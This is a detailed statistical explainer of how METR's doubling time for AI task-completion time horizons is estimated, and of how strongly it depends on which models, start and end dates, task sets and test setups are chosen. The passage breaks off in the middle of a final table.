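# How the doubling time of AI task horizons depends on the models and dates chosen

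## How the doubling time is calculated

Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete on their own has grown from a few seconds of a person's work to many hours. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tracks this growth with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates on a chart and fits a trend. The doubling time is how long the trend takes to double. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has likened the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from people including the computer scientist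 Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

The best-known estimate of the doubling time, about seven months, comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), published later that year at NeurIPS as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Fits restricted to recent models give four months or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives 3.6 months. All of these estimates come from converting each model's successes and failures into a time horizon, then fitting a line through the time horizons.

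### From test results to a time horizon

Most AI benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models fail nearly every task at first and pass nearly every task a few years later, after which the benchmark is no longer useful for measuring progress. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained that the team wanted a single scale for comparing models released many years apart, and chose the time that a task takes a person.

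Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, an existing collection whose tasks take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The team wrote the other 66, called "software atomic actions" (SWAA), to have tasks that the weak models of 2019 and 2020 could sometimes do. Each takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and a task of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

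To find the lengths, METR timed people: contractors with relevant professional experience on the longer tasks, its own staff on the shortest. The team collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate. (Two successes of 30 minutes and two hours have a geometric mean of one hour, against an ordinary average of 75 minutes.)

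These lengths are less precise than they look. In a later, larger set of 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the lengths were experts' estimates, because METR had no usable timings for those tasks. Leaving out failed attempts also biases the lengths downward, especially for long tasks, which people often failed more than half the time. The contractors were also new to each task, and on a handful of problems from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "one-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer an hour, but an insider might need only a few minutes.

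The models then attempt the same tasks, inside a program that lets them run commands and edit files. METR's current practice, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is six runs per task, each of which ends in success or failure after checks for cheating. Success falls off as tasks get longer. In its announcement of the original results, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organisation reported that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours. To reduce this pattern to one number per model, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from certain success to certain failure:

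P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. Logistic regression finds the h and β that best fit each model's results. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in the fit. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

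A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

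### From time horizons to a doubling time

As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the time horizons, so the first step does not build in any growth. Dates enter only now. Something that grows exponentially doubles in equal stretches of time, and on a logarithmic scale it follows a straight line. METR's trend is therefore a line through the logarithms:

log2(h) = a + b × (release date)

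The base-2 logarithm of h goes up by one each time h doubles, so the slope, b, is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1/b. For example, a slope of 1.76 doublings a year means a doubling time of 0.57 years, or 207 days. The constant a only sets the height of the line. The fitting method, least squares, finds the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

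Because the line is fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons, making all of METR's human times too long by the same factor would move the line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, but no version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

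Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend line. METR found a doubling time of under three months when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The people who estimated how long those problems take assumed an engineer already familiar with the code. That assumption shortens the estimates by a larger share for easy problems than for hard ones, and METR suspects that it explains at least part of the short doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian found that, in METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

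R-squared is usually reported alongside the slope. It is the share of the variation in log2(h) that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than a flat one at the average height. Kwa and colleagues report an R-squared of at least 0.96 across versions of their analysis. But their time horizons span more than eleven doublings, and over such a range a single line can have a high R-squared even if the growth rate changed. A high R-squared is therefore good evidence that growth was roughly exponential, but rather weak evidence that its rate was constant.

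The second figure is a bootstrap interval, which shows how much the doubling time might have changed with different tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It refits every time horizon and the trend to get a new doubling time, and repeats the whole process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. METR (2026) notes that such an interval reflects how much the estimate could change with an entirely new set of tasks, so it is too wide as a measure of run-to-run luck alone. It is also too narrow in one respect, because every draw uses the same list of models and so leaves out uncertainty over which models belong in the fit, which Kwa and colleagues tested separately.

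### The result of March 2025

The first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days, based on models from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The current version gives 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, or about five and a half to eight months. It also includes a measurement of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, after the first version. Most of the text refers to 12 frontier models (roughly, those with the longest time horizon so far when they came out), but the closing discussion refers to 11. One worked example in an appendix uses 218 days. All three doubling times round to seven months. In January 2026, METR fitted the original task set with models up to late 2025 and got 196 days (interval 162 to 223). It also labelled this seven months, although 196 days is closer to six and a half.

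In its announcement, METR was confident only that the trend was "roughly correct, at around 1-4 doublings per year", or a doubling time of about 3 to 12 months. That range is wider than the confidence interval.

### A check with two points

The headline doubling time is easy to check by hand. In the paper, GPT-2, released in February 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, has one of 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. That is 3,300 times as long, or about 11.7 doublings. Dividing the 74 months between the two releases by 11.7 gives 6.3 months per doubling.

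The paper's 207 days is 6.8 months. The shortcut gives a different figure partly because it uses only the two endpoints, GPT-2 and o3, so an error in either model's time horizon directly affects the result. GPT-2's time horizon is the less certain of the two. The model could not run in METR's test program, so the team entered failures for it on all the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Its time horizon therefore depends on the SWAA questions, some of which are multiple choice and can be answered correctly by guessing. If its time horizon were one second, the shortcut would give 5.8 months; at four seconds it would give 6.9. Uncertainty about o3 changes the result less. METR's January 2026 update lists o3 at 94 minutes on the old tasks and 121 on the new ones, which give 6.5 and 6.3 months.

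The models released between GPT-2 and o3 also affect the calculated doubling time. A straight line from GPT-2 to o3 passes through about 71 minutes in December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, but o1's measured time horizon was 39 minutes. Models like o1, which fall below the line near its later end, make a fit through all the points less steep and the doubling time longer. Ending the two-point calculation at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two months before o3 and had a time horizon of 56 minutes, gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, close to the fitted value.

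### What the difference means over a year

If the doubling time is D months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, so a difference of a few months in doubling time can make a large difference in annual growth. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, posted in early 2026, uses the same conversion to get growth of 3.3 times a year for the old seven-month trend and about ten times a year for a doubling time near 3.5 months.

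| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to go from 39 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 4.7 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 2.7 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times | 2.4 years |

The last column follows an example from Kwa and colleagues, who start with o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and ask when a model will reach 167 hours, about a month of human work. That requires eight doublings. They calculate that the date would slip by only 0.6 years if METR had overstated o1's time horizon by a factor of two, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in today's time horizons.

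The formulas leave an analyst with four choices to make before there is a slope to report:

- Which models to include. The fit can take in every model with a measured time horizon or only those that set a record, and METR has not measured every major release.
- Which dates to cover. The line can start with GPT-2 or several years later, and Kwa and colleagues themselves remarked that the trend may have sped up in 2024.
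- Which tasks to use. METR has since moved from its original 170 tasks to larger sets.
- What shape of trend to fit. Kwa and colleagues also tried steady linear growth and a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date, and both fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters, which with only 11 models could easily have ended up fitting noise. A trend that bends or keeps steepening would have no single doubling time, only a different one for each period.

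## Which models count as the frontier

METR fits its trend line only to frontier models, meaning those whose measured time horizon was the longest so far when they came out. Other models appear on the chart but do not affect the line. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from Time Horizon 1 (TH1) to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It reported that 17 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1 were frontier models, as were 11 of the 14 it had measured on TH1.1.

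METR labels these models "SoTA", short for "state of the art". The announcement does not define the term, but adding each later record-setting model to Kwa and colleagues' 12 frontier models gives METR's count of 17. The last of the 12 was o3, which METR's January list puts at 94 minutes on TH1. Five later models each beat the previous record: xAI's Grok 4 (109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), GPT-5 (138), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289).

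Some models only narrowly qualify. Claude Opus 4.1 held the record for two days in August 2025 before GPT-5 appeared. GPT-4o counts because its time horizon of 9.2 minutes is longer than the 8.5 minutes of an earlier GPT-4 version, although the 95% interval for that earlier version runs from 4 to 16 minutes.

Which model holds the record can also depend on the success rate used. When GPT-5 came out, the forum commenter tdko noted that Grok 4 had held the 50% record, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the 80% record at 20 minutes. METR's original method allows this because it fits a separate steepness to each model's success curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that a baseline with equally steep curves predicted results better than METR's method on 11 of 12 measures. With equal steepness, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the same model holds both records.

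### Other ways to choose the models

An analyst could instead fit the line to every measured model, to each developer's best models, to the best model of each quarter, or only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. There seem to be almost no published doubling times for these alternatives. The closest is 172 days, from an early fit by Kwa and colleagues to nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added later. But that fit also dropped the shortest tasks and all models from before 2023, so the difference from 207 days can't be due only to the choice of models.

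METR's published time horizons are enough for a rough comparison. The table shows the same least-squares fit applied to TH1 results for models released from March 2023 to November 2025. It omits o1-preview, which came out near the middle of the period and so has little effect on the slope.

| Models in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Record-holders (METR's rule) | 13 | 166 days |
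| Record-holders plus four models that missed the record | 17 | 162 days |
| Best model of each quarter | 9 | 161 days |
| OpenAI's own successive bests | 7 | 176 days |
| Anthropic's own successive bests, from March 2024 | 8 | 131 days |

For its record-holders since 2023, METR itself reports 165 days, so the rough method works well here.

Including the four near misses makes the line slightly steeper, because Claude 3 Opus, released fairly early (March 2024), had a time horizon of only 6.4 minutes, far below the line. The other three (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5) came out in 2025 and lie much closer to it. A fit to all 33 models would probably be flatter, because METR also measured several weaker open-weight models that year, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and these would pull down the late end of the line.

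OpenAI's and Anthropic's doubling times differ mostly because their trend lines start at different dates. OpenAI's begins a year earlier and includes a slow stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Starting it at GPT-4o, in May 2024, gives 128 days, close to Anthropic's 131.

Taking the best model of each quarter spaces the points more evenly than taking every record-holder, since 11 of the 17 record-holders on TH1 came out in the 18 months from June 2024. But a quarter with no strong release still contributes a point, which is why Claude 3 Opus is included.

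A trend line fitted only to open-weight models would measure how fast freely available models improve, not how fast the frontier advances. If these models trailed the frontier by a constant number of months, their line would have the same slope as the frontier line but sit further to the right. It would be steeper if they were catching up.

### Models that METR has not measured

These rules apply only to models that METR has measured. METR warns on its results page against treating its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. In August 2026, the page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon. The last addition, on May 8, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

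A METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. METR first sets up access and uses a small separate set of tasks to choose the model's agent software, then launches about a thousand runs. Runs often need restarting, and people have to check suspected cheating by hand. For open-weight models, METR also needs a hosting company that will not retain its private tasks. METR published o3's result on the day the model was released, Claude Opus 4.5's after 25 days, and Gemini 3 Pro's after 11 weeks.

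A late result does no lasting harm to the trend, because METR plots it at the model's release date. Until it arrives, though, the line lacks one of its most recent points. The effect on the slope depends on where the missing model would have been:

- A late model above the line pulls the slope up, so without it the doubling time comes out too long.
- A late model below the line pulls the slope down, so without it the doubling time comes out too short. A model can set a record and still be below the line, if it arrives later than the trend would predict.
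- For models released before the average date, both effects reverse.

In the 13-model fit, removing Claude Opus 4.5, which is well above the line, lengthens the doubling time from 166 to 173 days. Removing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier but is slightly below the line, shortens it to 165. Recent additions have mostly lowered the estimate. In February 2026, METR added five models to its TH1.1 results, including Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time since 2023 had been estimated at 131 days in January. After the additions, akimakimov recorded it as 123 days in *AGI Progress Journal*.

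Leaving out a record-holder can also bring another model into the fit. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4 has a time horizon of 101 minutes and does not count as a frontier model, because o3 had reached 121 minutes five weeks earlier. If METR had skipped o3, Opus 4 would have taken its place in the fit as a lower, later point.

When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models. Some were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, and others had been too far behind the frontier to matter. Three recent record-holders were missing at first: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their absence matters very little, because dropping them from the TH1 fit changes the doubling time by about two days. METR's since-2023 estimate fell by 34 days, from 165 to 131, when the task set changed, so almost all of that fall must come from changes in the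 models' scores.

Unreleased models are a larger unknown. METR's results page and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues cover public models. If developers' internal models were always three months ahead of their public ones, the internal trend would have the same slope, but a growing lead would make it steeper. Suppose the public doubling time is seven months and the internal lead grows from two months to five over two years. Internal models would then make 27 months of public progress in 24 months, a doubling time of 6.2 months.

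### Why a record tends to be too high

Choosing record-holders also introduces a statistical bias. Every measured time horizon contains some error, and the model with the highest measurement is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

Suppose five models have the same true time horizon and each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling. This size is realistic, because a 95% interval spans about four standard errors and GPT-5's interval on TH1, from 68 to 281 minutes, spans about two doublings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five measurements will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 0.6 doublings, too high. With a true horizon of two hours, the record would typically be about three hours. The expected error is 0.3 doublings with two models and nearly 0.8 with ten.

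The real bias is smaller because the models' errors are far from independent, and an error that raises all the time horizons equally doesn't change which model holds the record. All the models are tested on the same tasks, and tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A set that happens to contain easy tasks therefore raises every model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues say this makes them more confident in the slope than in any single model's result. The models also share errors in the human times, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error there could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

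If three-quarters of the variance in the errors is shared, the part that differs between models has half the original standard error, and the bias in the example falls to 0.3 doublings. METR's repeat measurements suggest that this is about right. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks using two software platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, o3 scored 94 and 78, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 and 59. Across all five, the differences imply an error of roughly a quarter of a doubling per measurement. The unshared error is probably somewhat higher, because a model that happened to suit METR's tasks would do well on both platforms. However, competing models are rarely equally able, and the bias is smaller when one is clearly better than the others.

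A constant bias would not change the doubling time. The slope steepens only if the bias grows, either because more models compete for the record or because the measurements become noisier. Both have happened. OpenAI made the first six record-holders, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o. Anthropic joined in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and xAI a year later with Grok 4. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the latest estimates were much noisier than those of 2025, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to estimate how long those tasks take people. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

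But growing bias has only a modest effect on the doubling time. The record-holders since 2023 cover about six doublings on TH1. If 0.3 of those came from growing bias, the true doubling time would be about 175 days instead of 166. A bias of that size is far too small to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one. It matters more for fits to short periods. In a one-year fit with a doubling time of four months, 0.3 doublings would be a tenth of the measured growth, and the true doubling time would be nearly four and a half months.

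### Leaving out one model at a time

With so few points, a single model might account for much of the slope. A leave-one-out test checks this by removing each model in turn and refitting the line. If the doubling time barely changes, it doesn't depend heavily on any one model.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on METR's data, but one is easy to run on the 13 record-holders above. With all 13 included, the doubling time is 166 days.

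| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 144 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 173 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 173 days |
| Any one of the other ten | 165 to 168 days |

GPT-4 has the largest effect on the slope because it is the earliest model in the fit, nearly two years before the average date. A point's pull on the slope, called its leverage, grows with its distance from the average date. GPT-4 also lies above the line, so removing it lowers the early end of the line and makes the slope steeper. In METR's full fit, which starts in 2019, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are further from the average date than GPT-4 and have more leverage.

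Removing even the most exceptional of the recent record-holders, Claude Opus 4.5, changes the estimate by only about 4%, which is fairly reassuring. But because the test removes only one model at a time, it can't detect an error that several models share.

METR's papers provide a partial check on how much o3 affects the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Yet their estimated doubling time fell by only five days between the version of their paper without o3 and the version with it. They also redrew the list of models 10,000 times in a bootstrap to see how much the forecast date of a one-month time horizon would move. They did not report the doubling time with each model removed in turn. They had little confidence in the trend from 2024 onwards because it contained only seven frontier models.

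Leave-one-out scores can also compare different shapes of trend, since they measure how well a curve fitted to the rest of the data predicts the part left out. The post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used them to compare four shapes on the TH1.1 data and found that the four scored about equally well, although their forecasts differed sharply. This comparison doesn't measure how much any one AI model affects the slope.

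### Release dates and test conditions

The date given to a model can change which models hold the record. Kwa and colleagues define the release date as the day the developer first publicly announced the model. Most models became available on or near that day, but OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. METR uses the April date. With the December date, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would never have held the record, because o3 would have been ahead of it, but the doubling time in the 13-model fit would change by less than a day. Kwa and colleagues also replaced release dates with estimates of when each model was trained, in one of a series of checks that left their results largely unchanged.

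The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the later models were better than the originals, these early points would be too high and the trend line too flat.

The agent software used to test models can also determine which one holds the record. METR used to run its tests on a platform called Vivaria and now uses Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes on one platform, below GPT-5's TH1 record of 138. It scored 164 on the other, which would have been enough for the record unless GPT-5 had also improved there. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect. But when it ran three models on the TH1.1 tasks, results on the two platforms were similar, with o3 scoring 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other.

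METR adapts the software to some models, which is reasonable because a model that can't use its tools properly will score below its real ability. For the original paper, most models used the same simple program, but o1-preview and o1 had different ones because they struggled to use tools. The program for o1 had the model propose six actions at each step, score them all twice, and carry out the best. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. Those two models both set records, and some of their lead may come from the extra work.

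Token budgets, which limit how much text a model can process and produce in a run, seem less important. In the original paper, every model for which METR had cost data did better with a larger budget, but most stopped improving far below the limit. METR now checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. A budget that was too small would mainly lower the time horizons of models that work at length, and could keep one of them from setting a record.

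## How the estimate changes with the start date

METR published doubling times for three start dates when it announced TH1.1 in January 2026. The longest doubling time is more than twice the shortest. The table also includes a fit to models from 2025 alone.

| Models released since | First model in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (stitched trend) | GPT-2 | 14 | 196 days | not published |
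| 2023 | GPT-4 | 11 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 9 | 89 days | not published |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | about three months as reported, 120 days on a refit | not published |

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. For the 2019 figure, it combined these models' old TH1 time horizons with the 11 new time horizons, which is why the trend is called stitched. METR gives the count of 11, and the counts for 2024 and 2025 follow from the release dates.

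The three-month figure for 2025 comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which also gives four months for 2024 and 2025 together. But METR's own fits give doubling times of just under three months since 2024 and just over four since 2023, so the essay seems to have dated the start of each trend a year too late. A least-squares fit to the four record-holding models of 2025, with time horizons of 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes, gives 120 days, or about four months, so starting in 2025 seems to give a longer doubling time than starting in 2024.

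The start date affects the estimated doubling time far more than errors in the human times, which ErnestScribbler found to have little effect. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 (2 seconds) and GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes on the new tasks), the record time horizon doubled about every 222 days. Over the next 14 months it rose only to about 5 minutes, with GPT-4o. It then doubled six times in the 18 months to Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. A fit from 2024 gives a shorter doubling time than a fit from 2019 because it covers only this last period, instead of averaging over all three.

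Some of that speed may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and 2.6 of the six doublings since GPT-4o lie in that range. The 2025 fit starts at an hour, well above that range. That could be one reason it shows slower growth, though four models are too few to be sure.

### How much the long fit depends on three models

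Moving the start date from 2019 to 2023 removes only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Together they have a lot of leverage, which can be calculated exactly:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S

In this formula, n is the number of models, x is the model's release date, x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over all the models. If a point had a leverage of 1, the line would have to pass through it. For a straight line, the leverages add up to 2, because the fit has two unknowns, a height and a slope.

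Only the second term concerns the slope. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines from the centre of the data to each point, and the second term is each point's weight in that average.

For the 14 models in the stitched trend, the average release date is 9 November 2023. GPT-2 came out 1,729 days before that, and 1,729 squared is about 2.99 million. S, the sum of these squared gaps for all 14 models, is about 6.91 million, so GPT-2 has 43% of the weight on the slope.

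| Model | Release date | Distance from the average date | Leverage | Weight on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 4.7 years before | 0.50 | 43% |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 3.5 years before | 0.30 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 1.7 years before | 0.12 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.0 years after | 0.15 | 8% |
| The other ten together | March 2023 to August 2025 | | 0.92 | 21% |

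The three oldest models account for 71% of the weight in the slope estimate. The ten models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which include nearly all the models people mean by recent progress, account for about a fifth.

Dropping the old models only shifts the leverage to others. In the fit from 2023, two versions of GPT-4 have 54% of the weight, and METR had just lowered its estimates of their time horizons by 35% and 57% when it changed the tasks. In the fit from 2024, Claude Opus 4.5 alone has 37%. In the fit to 2025 models it has 51%, and the 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the other three models unchanged, the 2025 doubling time would be 192 days if Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon were at the bottom of that interval and 81 days if it were at the top. This range exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because the models' errors are partly shared, but a fit to four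 models clearly can't distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of six.

### How good the early measurements are

METR's time horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are based on much less evidence than those for later models. In the first version of its paper, METR reported that models from before 2023 failed every task outside SWAA, the set of tasks that take people a few seconds. Their time horizons therefore depend entirely on SWAA's 66 short questions, which fall into five families: three kinds of decision, one of code completion and one of arithmetic.

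METR also timed SWAA questions differently from the longer tasks. The timer for the longer tasks included the time people spent reading the instructions and finding their way around, while the SWAA timer left out the time needed to take in the context and stopped as soon as the person chose an answer, which makes a big difference for a two-second question. METR noted that the models' success rates jump at about one minute, where the SWAA questions end and the longer tasks begin. Timing SWAA in the same way as the other tasks would probably have given the oldest models longer time horizons and increased the doubling time of the long trend.

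Other problems have the opposite effect. METR's success curve doesn't account for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions, where a guess has a 25% chance of being right, though METR says this makes no meaningful difference to its results. The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) may also have been better than the originals.

The agent software also differed between the short and long tasks. All models answered the SWAA questions through a simple prompt, but they had to issue commands in a set format for the longer tasks. In one run, GPT-3's stand-in kept writing commands in the wrong format even after a reminder, so its zero on the longer tasks partly reflects an inability to use the tools. METR used the stand-in's zero to justify the zeros it entered for GPT-2, and removing the GPT-2 zeros had a negligible effect.

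These three models would have failed nearly all of the new long tasks in TH1.1, so running them on those tasks would hardly have changed their time horizons. But the stitched trend joins old measurements to new ones at the point where the GPT-4 results dropped.

The leverage calculation shows how much these problems could matter:

- If GPT-2's true time horizon was one second instead of two, the long doubling time falls from 196 to 187 days. At four seconds, it rises to 207.
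- If the stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had twice the time horizons of the originals, it falls to 187 days.
- If all three early time horizons are twice too long, it falls to 178 days.
- To bring it down to 131 days, all three would have to be about 30 times too long.

The early points are rough but good enough for the long fit. Ordinary measurement error can't explain the gap between 196 and 131 days. If time horizons had doubled every 131 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4, whose horizon is 3.5 minutes, GPT-2's horizon would have been less than a tenth of a second. Either growth was slower before 2023, or the scale based on second-long questions doesn't match the one based on hour-long tasks.

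### Whether to keep them

The main reason to keep the early models is that they spread the release dates over a longer period, which makes the fitted slope more precise. The slope's uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of S. If the models scatter equally around each line, the slope from 2019 is about three times as precise as the slope from 2023, and five times as precise as the slope from 2024. One lucky release or one quiet year also changes a long fit less. The long fit covers a burst of progress, a lull and another burst, and a forecast for several years ahead may well cover a similar mix.

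In March 2025, METR fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, without any SWAA tasks, and got a doubling time of 191 days. The full fit from 2019 gave 212 days. Extended into the past, the shorter trend ran close to the older models' results, which had not been used to fit it. That was decent evidence that the second-long and hour-long tasks were measuring the same thing. The two fits no longer agree. With the later models and new tasks, the fit from 2023 is much steeper than the long one, and METR noted that the stitched trend is slightly less straight than the original.

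The argument for dropping the early models is that they were a different kind of system. GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued text. They could not run a command, read the error message and try again, which is most of what the later tasks require. METR's paper said that tasks of under a minute test knowledge that programmers need, but "do not require agency". Someone who wants to know how quickly AI agents are improving might reasonably leave out the early models because they weren't agents.

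Whether to include the early points depends on the purpose of the estimate. They belong in the fit for the average rate since 2019, but are of little help in estimating the current rate. METR already acknowledged, when it announced the original result, that there were reasons to expect trends since 2024 to predict the future better than older ones.

### Where the faster figure came from

METR knew before it published anything that the doubling time was sensitive to the start date. In its early fit without the SWAA tasks, time horizons doubled about every six months from 2023 onwards, but about every three months when the fit used only the 2024 models. METR concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, so it wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend line back to 2019 and get a steadier estimate. The early models added this way now account for most of the long fit.

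The faster rate stayed in the paper as a secondary result. The first version gave a doubling time of 104 days for models released in 2024, and noted that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run line. METR found the gap hard to distinguish from noise, although it persisted under other methods, such as giving partial credit for incomplete work. The paper's forecast based on 2024 and 2025 used only six models, and would have brought forward the predicted date when AI can complete month-long tasks by about two and a half years.

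In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025). He thought the faster pace in 2025 might be a one-time jump with o3, followed by a return to something like the historical rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

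Greenblatt's doubling time for 2024 is 185 days and METR's is 104, and the difference seems to come from the start date. Greenblatt didn't give a formula, but counting doublings from the last record of one year to the last record of the next reproduces both of his yearly figures almost exactly. The time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, which gives 180 days per doubling. The same calculation from o1 to GPT-5 gives 135 days. METR's fit starts in May 2024 with GPT-4o, the first record-holder released that year, so it leaves out the previous six months, when the record barely moved.

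These yearly figures also depend heavily on the date used for o3. Greenblatt counted it in 2025, when it was released. Using its announcement date of 20 December 2024 instead, and assuming that the announced and released versions were equally able, the same calculation gives doubling times of 119 days for 2024 and 415 days for 2025, which makes 2024 the faster year instead of 2025.

After METR published TH1.1, *METR Time Horizons* treated the update as confirmation that the doubling time since 2024 was much shorter than seven months. By then there were nine record-holders from 2024 and 2025 on the new tasks, compared with six on the old ones; the additions were o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is better evidence than METR had in March 2025, but nine models is still a small sample, and the tasks had also changed. With the same start date, the old tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days.

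### The last date matters as much

Each new record-holder also changes the end of the fit, as the next table shows. The table uses the old tasks, because METR measured three more 2025 record-holders on them, and again leaves out o1-preview.

| Last model in the fit | Starting in 2023 | Starting in 2024 | Starting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 230 days | 113 days | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 188 days | 115 days | 68 days (two models) |
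| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 174 days | 129 days | 160 days |
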